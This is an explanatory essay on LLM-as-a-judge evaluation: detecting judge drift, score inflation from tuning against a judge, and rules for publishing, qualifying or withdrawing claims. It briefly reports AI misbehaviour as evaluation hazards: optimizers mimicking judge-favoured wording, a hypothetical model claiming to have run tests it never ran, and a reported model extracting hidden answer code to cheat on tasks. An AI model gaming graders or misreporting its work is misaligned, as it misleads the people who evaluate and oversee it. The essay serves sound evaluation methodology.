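### Did the candidate change, or the judge?

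A provider can also change a judge without announcing it. If a product's average score then falls, its developer can't tell from the score alone whether the product has become worse or the judge stricter. The developer can find out whether the judge has changed by scoring the anchors again. Their text and human labels never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this into a continuous monitor. After every few new outputs, the judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor compares the gap between its score and the human label with the average gap at the start. The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the judge is unchanged. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

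1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. (A second bet, with the sign reversed, looks for a shift the other way.) If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five dimensions and two directions there are ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

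An ordinary significance test repeated after every anchor has no such guarantee. At the usual 5% level, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

A separate test tracks the scores of new outputs. If only that test raises an alarm, the monitor attributes the change to the product. If the anchors' scores also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a set waiting period, it attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the product alarm may come first.

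Yitao Li tested the monitor on a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection depended heavily on how many anchors there were and how often the judge scored an anchor.

| Anchors | One anchor scored per | Detected, chatbot answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 outputs | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
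| 150 | 8 outputs | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 outputs | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The 60 runs are simulated streams drawn from the same items, so they show how reliably the monitor detects this one replacement, not 60 different ones. Detection was also slow, typically taking about 500 outputs in the best case. The monitor could not have attributed the change to the product, because its product test detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

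Attribution was harder with a stricter scoring prompt. On chatbot answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 outputs, and in 10 with a period of 300. On summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the longer period eliminated these errors.

If the product and the judge change together, the monitor reports only the change in the judge, so the developer has to check the product again. The monitor can also miss a change in the judge that affects just one topic, because it pools the anchors across topics. If people's standards change, the old labels are no longer a valid reference.

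When the evaluator knows the date of an upgrade, a simpler test is enough. Both versions score the same anchors, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100. For an 80% chance of detection, the approximate number of anchors is

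m = 7.8 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest shift that matters)²

If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 80 points, detecting a 50-point shift takes about 20 anchors, and detecting a 25-point shift takes about 80 anchors.

When the judge has been upgraded between two evaluations, rescoring the saved earlier outputs with the new judge is safer than subtracting the anchors' shift from the candidate's, because both averages then come from one configuration. Suppose a candidate's average rises from 7.0 in spring to 7.6 in autumn, while the anchors' average rises by 0.4 after the upgrade. Subtraction gives an improvement of 0.2, which is correct only if the upgrade raised scores equally for the anchors and the candidate's outputs. That would be false after an upgrade like Gemma's, where the shift depended on quality. Even with rescoring, the new judge's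 error rates may still differ between the spring and autumn outputs.

### Candidates tuned on the judge's score

A judge's validation can lapse even if the judge doesn't change. Developers often use a judge's scores to select outputs, revise prompts or train a model, and this changes the outputs it scores later. Scoring errors that were rare in the validation sample can then become common, because the process favors any output that scores well, even if the score is wrong.

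Even random errors inflate the scores of selected outputs. Suppose quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs will score about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.25 points above average, and the rest will be error in its favor. Selection still improves quality in this example. But if the judge has a systematic weakness, such as a preference for certain phrases, continued tuning can raise the score without raising quality at all. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimizer that ended up imitating wording the judge rewarded, because this raised the score more easily than greater precision did. The size of the problem varies, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) sensibly warns against fitting one general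 law to studies with such different tasks and measures.

A judge can also be too weak to guide improvement, even if nothing exploits it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert images of tables into code and then revise its work seven times using a judge's feedback. Average similarity to the correct table, measured exactly on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on financial tables and barely changed on a more varied set of documents. No method of choosing a version by the judge's score did better on both datasets than keeping the first version.

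Rewriting itself, rather than the judge's feedback, was the main cause of the decline, since removing the feedback left the average loss unchanged on the 99 tables that Kim compared. The judge often failed to detect the decline, and it gave the same score to 49% of pairs of different versions of the financial tables. Kim also cites research in which a judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with quality overall, but using them to pick the best of several answers achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. Agreement across a whole dataset doesn't show that a judge can choose between similar answers to the same prompt.

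Zhang and Yang looked for overfitting to a judge and did not find it. A model revised 40 proposals over six rounds in response to feedback from a judge in a different model family. Fresh scores from that judge rose by 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.53). Another 20 proposals went through generic revision without the feedback. Judges from a third family scored revision with feedback 0.06 standard deviations higher than generic revision (−0.17 to 0.30), which is compatible with no difference. An early analysis of nine proposals had seemed to show a significant difference, but it disappeared in the full sample.

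The result rules out a judge-specific effect of 0.26 standard deviations or more in this setting, but effects of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible. The setting was also fairly mild, because the judge kept no memory between rounds and six rounds of revision optimize against a judge far less than training a model on its scores does. The experiment also could not detect gains from errors that the two judge families share, because other language models did the checking.

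## When should a claim be published, qualified or withdrawn?

The same judge scores can support one claim but not another, so an evaluator has to decide on each claim separately. If the evidence supports a claim as written, the evaluator can publish it. If the evidence supports only a narrower version, the evaluator qualifies the claim by replacing it with that version. If the evidence doesn't support even a narrower version, the evaluator withholds the claim or, if it has already been published, withdraws it and tells readers.

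### A procedure for deciding

1. Write the exact sentence. "A is best" leaves out what A is best at and on which prompts. "A answers more questions of this kind correctly than B or C" includes both.
2. Identify the kind of claim: an absolute score, a difference, a rank, the crossing of a threshold or a change over time.
3. Before seeing any scores, write down the judge configuration, the comparisons, the checks, the limit for each check, and the narrower sentence to use if a check fails.
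4. Run every check and keep all the results, including the failures.
5. If every check passes, publish the sentence. If one fails, publish the narrower sentence, provided that it doesn't depend on the failed check. Otherwise withhold or withdraw the claim.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It treats preregistration as best practice, and asks evaluators not only to list their hypotheses but also to write and approve a draft report before they start work with the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers is useful because evaluators have to write how they would report a disappointing result before they know whether they will get one.

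The guidance also recommends separate items for tuning and for the reported results, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation as a starting point. This advice concerns the candidate's prompts, but it applies equally to a judge's rubric. If an evaluator revises a rubric until the judge agrees with a set of human labels, that agreement will overstate how well the judge does on new answers. The suggested split suits a small benchmark badly. Keeping 20% of 500 prompts for the final evaluation would raise the standard error from 2 points to about 4.5.

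Putting limits in writing helps readers as well as evaluators. Before testing the newest judges, Norman and colleagues predicted that kappas on MT-Bench would all fall within 5 points of each other. The actual spread was 13.5 points. Among the top ten judges it was 6.5 points, which they describe as "approaching" the predicted ceiling. Because they published the 5-point limit, readers can see that the prediction failed.

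### The evidence for each kind of claim

The last column of the table shows where each rule comes from. Derived rules follow mathematically from their assumptions, and empirical rules rest on experimental results.

| Kind of claim | Evidence needed to publish it | Narrower sentence if the evidence is missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Human labels on a random sample of the candidate's own outputs, or judge error rates known to apply to them | "This judge marked 72% of A's answers correct" | Derived |
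| Difference | A paired difference whose interval excludes zero, and evidence that unequal judge errors did not cause it | "This judge scores A above B" | Derived, though only experiments can show how unequal the errors are |
| Rank | Every comparison that the rank depends on, corrected for their number, and a second judge family | A range of ranks | Derived for the correction, empirical for the second family |
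| Crossing of a threshold | An interval that lies wholly above the mark, after correction for the judge's errors near it | "A scored above the mark with this judge" | Derived |
| Change over time | Old and new outputs scored by one judge configuration | Both scores, each with its judge, and no claim of change | Empirical, because upgrades have shifted scores unevenly |

Every row also depends on a convention, since nothing in mathematics requires an interval to be a 95% one.

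### Five sentences about A, B and C

Suppose an LLM judge grades answers from candidates A, B and C to the same 500 prompts and marks 72%, 69% and 66% of them correct, respectively. Only A's lead over C is clearly larger than the noise. A judge from a second model family then scores the same answers and reverses the order of A and B. People also grade each candidate's answers to 300 of the prompts, chosen at random.

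| Grader | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 72% | 69% | 66% |
| Second judge | 68% | 71% | 62% |
| People | 65% | 64% | 56% |

The rubric also has an honesty dimension, which needs a reliability of at least 0.70. The first judge scored the honesty of 200 answers under two wordings of the prompt. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.64. Last year's version of the first judge gave last year's version of A a score of 66%, and A's developer has already announced an improvement.

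| Sentence | Decision | What the evaluator can print |
|---|---|---|
| "A is best" | Qualify | "A and B answer more of these questions correctly than C. The evidence does not separate A from B." |
| "A beats C" | Publish | "A answers more of these questions correctly than C, by about 9 points (95% interval 2 to 16)." |
| "A is right 72% of the time" | Qualify | "A is right about 65% of the time (60% to 70%). The first judge gave it 72%." |
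| "A is more honest" | Withhold | "The judge's honesty scores were too unreliable to compare the candidates." |
| "A improved since last year" | Withdraw | "We have not shown that A improved." |

The results don't support the claim "A is best". A's lead over B is within the noise for the first judge, the second judge scores B higher, and people put A ahead by 1 point. If A and B differ on a quarter of the prompts, the corrected interval for that 1-point lead runs from −5.8 to 7.8. Averaging the two judges' scores would give A and B 70% each, but only because the conflicting results happen to cancel out, so the tie wouldn't show that A and B are equal.

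The claim that A beats C would be weaker without the human labels, even though A leads by 6 points under both judges, with a corrected interval of 1.3 to 10.7. A judge may err differently on A and C. If its sensitivity and specificity each differ between the two candidates by at most d points, unequal errors can shift the raw gap by at most d. The judges' scores alone would therefore rule out a false lead only if d were below 1.3 points, which few evaluators could show. The human labels avoid this problem because they compare the candidates directly. A leads by 9 points on the human labels, with a corrected interval of 2.4 to 15.6 under the same assumption about how often the candidates differ.

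The 72% accurately describes what the first judge did, but it is a poor estimate of how often A is right because it lies above the whole interval from the human labels. Printing both figures is better than quietly replacing one with the other, because readers who see 72% elsewhere can then tell where it came from.

The whole interval for honesty lies below the limit, so the dimension failed outright, and collecting more answers would not change that. The failure stands regardless of which candidate had the higher honesty score.

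To test the claimed improvement, the evaluator has the current judge rescore last year's saved answers. Those answers now score 71%, so A's gain is 1 point, with an interval of −2.9 to 4.9. The other 5 points of the announced gain came from the change of judge.

### Dropping a dimension after seeing its scores

An evaluator is right to discard an unreliable dimension if the decision doesn't depend on which candidate the dimension favors. Seeing the scores first can bias that decision, because almost every dimension has some fault and people look harder for faults in results they dislike.

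Suppose A and B are equally good on five dimensions, and the differences between their scores are independent and equally noisy. A standard test on the average of all five would wrongly declare A better 2.5% of the time. If the evaluator first drops the dimension on which A does worst relative to B, then tests the remaining four as if they had been chosen in advance, the rate rises to about 7%. Dropping the two worst raises it to about 12%. If each difference has a standard error of 2 points, dropping the worst dimension also gives A an average lead of about 0.6 points when the true lead is zero.

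The evaluator can hide the candidates' names until the gate decisions are final, so that the names don't influence those decisions. Fixing the coefficient and the limit in advance also helps, because a dimension that fails one reasonable test may well pass another.

A reliability gate can bias a report even when the evaluator follows it perfectly. Reliability coefficients fall when the answers differ little in quality, so a gate tends to remove the dimensions on which the candidates are alike. The remaining dimensions make the candidates look more different than they are. A report should therefore list every dimension in the original plan and give the coefficient of each one that failed, for example "honesty: failed, 0.55". Without that entry, a reader may assume that nobody checked honesty, when in fact the evaluator looked for a difference and could not measure it.

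### What the published protocols require

Norman and colleagues propose that evaluators take five steps before deploying a judge. They should use a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa as the headline figure, show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and run it at least three times with caching turned off. They should also test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. If test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95, they should confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

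Those last two numbers are the protocol's only limits on results, and a weak judge can satisfy them. Llama 3.3 70B passes with a position bias of 0.057, although its kappa for recognizing correct answers on JudgeBench was only 0.283. A judge with a reliability of 0.90 and a position bias of 0.20 would not trigger the last check. Norman and colleagues included both limits in a prediction they wrote before testing the newest judges. But the two judges that matched the prediction were older models, so Norman and colleagues may already have known those results.

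Ayyagari's protocol for leaderboards requires at least five runs, a report of the share of items on which the verdict ever changed, and publication of every score from every run. Two neighboring candidates count as tied unless their order holds in 97.5% of paired resamples, which is stricter than the 95% Ayyagari used to count ties in the main study. The leaderboard should also use judges from two families, or else name the judge and warn that another might give a different order. The protocol doesn't require human labels, so a leaderboard could follow it completely and still rank candidates by something other than quality.

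Fiedler says evaluators should state whether a score is raw or corrected, which outputs the calibration labels came from, and what sources of randomness the interval covers. For comparisons, they should also report J for each candidate and the difference between them. Fiedler sets no numerical limits and treats these figures as warnings. When they look bad, evaluators should weaken the claim rather than choose the correction method that gives the most favorable answer.

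Yang and colleagues ask for an audit trail that includes how many items produced a readable verdict, what the program did with the rest, and the raw outputs. They apply this standard to their own debate experiment. Because it lacked a log of unreadable responses, they call its large gain in accuracy suggestive and draw no conclusion about debate.

| Rule | Proposed by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report agreement corrected for chance | Norman and colleagues | Derived |
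| Show each pair of answers in both orders | Norman and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Empirical |
| Run the judge at least three times, or at least five | Norman and colleagues; Ayyagari | Convention |
| Keep position bias below 0.10 | Norman and colleagues | Convention |
| Treat neighbors as tied unless a paired test separates them | Ayyagari | Derived, with a conventional confidence level |
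| Use two judge families or name the judge | Ayyagari | Empirical, though the number two is a convention |
| Report J for each candidate | Fiedler | Derived |
| Correct for the number of comparisons | Yang and colleagues | Derived |
| Report how strongly a panel's errors correlate | Yang and colleagues | Derived |
| Log unreadable verdicts | Yang and colleagues | Empirical |

Ayyagari also reports that gaps of less than 3 points on Arena-Hard, or 0.2 points on MT-Bench, do not support a claim that one model is better. These cut-offs are easy to misuse because they come from particular prompts and ten particular candidates, and Ayyagari says that they are not universal constants.

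### Where the protocols conflict

The disagreement over whether to use three runs or five matters least, because neither is enough to trust a single verdict. Even if all three runs agree, the 95% interval for the probability that another run would give the opposite verdict extends to 56%.

The choice of headline statistic has larger consequences. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 has a Youden's J of 0.60 however many of the answers are correct, but its kappa is 0.60 when half are correct, 0.47 when 90% are, and 0.10 when 99% are. A low kappa may therefore reflect a bad judge or just a lopsided set of answers. Kappa is a reasonable replacement for raw agreement, as Norman and colleagues recommend, but an evaluator who wants to correct a score needs the sensitivity and specificity that Fiedler asks for.

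Two papers give opposite advice on length bias. Norman and colleagues recommend giving it less prominence under standard pairwise rubrics, because they found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts. Yang and colleagues require a test in which the evaluator adds harmless padding to an answer. On that test, their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The papers tested mostly different judges, but their methods also differ. Across natural answers, a judge's preference for length on some items can cancel its preference for brevity on others. Padding changes only the length, so it is the better test for a report that compares a wordy candidate with a terse one.

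Using the same grader for every candidate is necessary for a fair comparison, but it doesn't ensure one. Fiedler used one judge and one prompt for two candidates, and the judge accepted far more of one candidate's correct biology answers than of the other's. This result conflicts with official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that using the same rubric and grader ensures that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in how they are judged.

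Under the same guidance, evaluators should validate a judge against people on a representative sample and keep the judge's logs. The guidance gives no sample size or minimum agreement. It does not cover the interpretation of results, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which probably include tests of honesty. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. One of the practices is titled "Report Qualified Claims", according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). That is the right principle, but evaluators still have to decide how much evidence each claim needs.

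### Do the protocols prevent false claims?

Nobody has yet tested any of these protocols decisively. To do so, researchers would need to have evaluators apply a protocol to many comparisons with known answers, without seeing those answers, and then count both the false claims the evaluators published and the true ones they withheld.

Fiedler's mathematics and biology comparisons allow a very small retrospective test. In those comparisons, sharing calibration between candidates produced four confident false leads. A rule against sharing whenever J, sensitivity or specificity clearly differed between the candidates would have prevented three. That is encouraging, but both judges graded the same answers, and it is easy to find a rule that fits results you already know.

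An ordering that holds in every run of every judge is stable, but it may still be false, because the judges could share an error. Ayyagari's test of expected orderings measures something other than stability.

The fullest record of applying limits set in advance comes from a company, Squoosh. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had an LLM judge predict which of two versions of a web page had won a real experiment with customers. The judge's kappa was 0.141 over 330 experiments. On the experiments with statistically significant results, it was 0.108, with an interval that included zero.

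Dooskin then looked only at pages on which the judge's repeated votes mostly agreed. With one of four cut-offs, kappa on the significant experiments rose to 0.311 (0.025 to 0.555). Dooskin chose this cut-off after seeing the results, and therefore labeled the finding exploratory and wrote down a rule for a stricter test, on unanimous votes in 109 other experiments. The 33 unanimous predictions had a kappa of −0.100. The judge was right on 75.8% of these, but always choosing the second version would have been right on 93.9%.

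The rule classified this result as inconclusive. A sound confirmation would have needed about 140 unanimous predictions, so Dooskin had decided beforehand that 33 could not confirm the finding, however good they looked. The original claim therefore kept its exploratory label. The limits had less effect on the rest of the text, where Dooskin still writes that confident predictions carry "real signal" and lists them among the uses the evidence supports. Nobody knows yet whether the claim is false, so we can't tell whether the rule prevented a false claim.

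### When a strict gate hides a true warning

Strict limits reduce false claims but also withhold more true ones. That is usually a good tradeoff for marketing claims, but less suitable for safety warnings. Suppose a new version of A produces harmful outputs 2% of the time, twice the old rate. With 1,000 outputs from each version and a perfect judge, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the increase only about 45% of the time, so an evaluator who publishes only significant results would fail to report it more often than not.

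The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of publishing a false warning, S the cost of withholding a true one, and p the probability that the warning is true given all the evidence. Publishing has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + S)

If withholding a true warning would do nine times as much harm as publishing a false one, the evaluator should publish whenever the warning is more than 10% likely to be true. Waiting until it is 95% likely to be true makes sense only if a false warning would do 19 times as much harm as withholding a true one. The evaluator can't get this probability from a significance test, because a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that a claim is 95% likely to be true. Estimates of the harms are rough, and whoever makes them may have an interest in the result. A false warning about a product harms its developer, while withholding a true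 one mostly harms its users, which is a good reason to let an outside evaluator choose the standard.

A low standard for publication can also do harm if it gives readers many false alarms. Most of the harmful-output judge's 387 flags were wrong, so publishing the raw count would have misled readers. People could first read the 387 outputs and then publish only those they confirm as harmful.

Although the honesty dimension failed its gate, its answers can still support a warning. Suppose people review the answers with low honesty scores and find six in which A claims to have run a test that it never ran. The judge's scores are still too unreliable to support "A is more honest" or "A is less honest". But the six confirmed examples are enough to establish that "A sometimes claims to have run tests that it did not run", and the scores were used only to find them. A gate should therefore block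 only the sentences that depend on unreliable scores and leave the evaluator free to use the underlying answers. It should also be harder to publish reassurance than a warning like this, since no number of clean answers can prove that a problem doesn't exist.

### A qualified result and a withdrawal

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show the other outcomes. They involve the same kind of decision, although neither depends on an LLM judge.

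The qualified result comes from a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

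| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement, although it could have published only the 11.3 hours that its standard method produced. Fixing the method in advance protects readers from an evaluator who picks the most convenient number, but it doesn't make the method right, so readers also need to know when another reasonable choice would change the answer more than twentyfold.

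METR still concluded, more narrowly, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A narrower claim needs its own evidence, and this evidence is less independent than METR's own tests would have been. METR also told readers that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and that they should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A strict publication rule that removed the unstable time horizon might also have removed the reason it was unstable, the model's high rate of cheating, which is arguably the more important finding for safety.

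In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks graded automatically by running tests. The retraction doesn't change the scores in other people's reports, but anyone who relied on the recommendation as evidence that the benchmark measures coding ability now needs other evidence.

### What a correction notice should contain

A correction notice has to let someone who relied on the old claim work out what to change. It should quote the original sentence, give its date, and say plainly whether the evaluator is withdrawing it or narrowing it. It should then explain the cause, give the new result with its interval, and list the other claims that depend on the same scores. For A's announced improvement, it could read:

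> On 3 March we wrote that A had improved since last year. We withdraw that claim. We had scored the two versions of A with different versions of the judge. When the same version judges both, the difference is 1 point (95% interval −2.9 to 4.9), not 6. Our March chart of A's progress has the same error. Our claim that A beats C does not depend on it. The scores and judge logs for both evaluations are available with this notice.

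The withdrawal should claim only what the evidence supports. An interval from −2.9 to 4.9 doesn't rule out an improvement in A, so "A did not improve" would also be unsupported.

The evaluator needs good records to write such a notice. The International Network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation and storing the model version, provider, settings and full logs with the results. With those records, the evaluator can find every claim that relied on the faulty version.

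The notice belongs on the page where the claim first appeared and wherever else the evaluator repeated it, such as a model's release announcement. If the evaluator edited the old page without a notice, anyone who had already copied the claim would have no way to learn that it was wrong.
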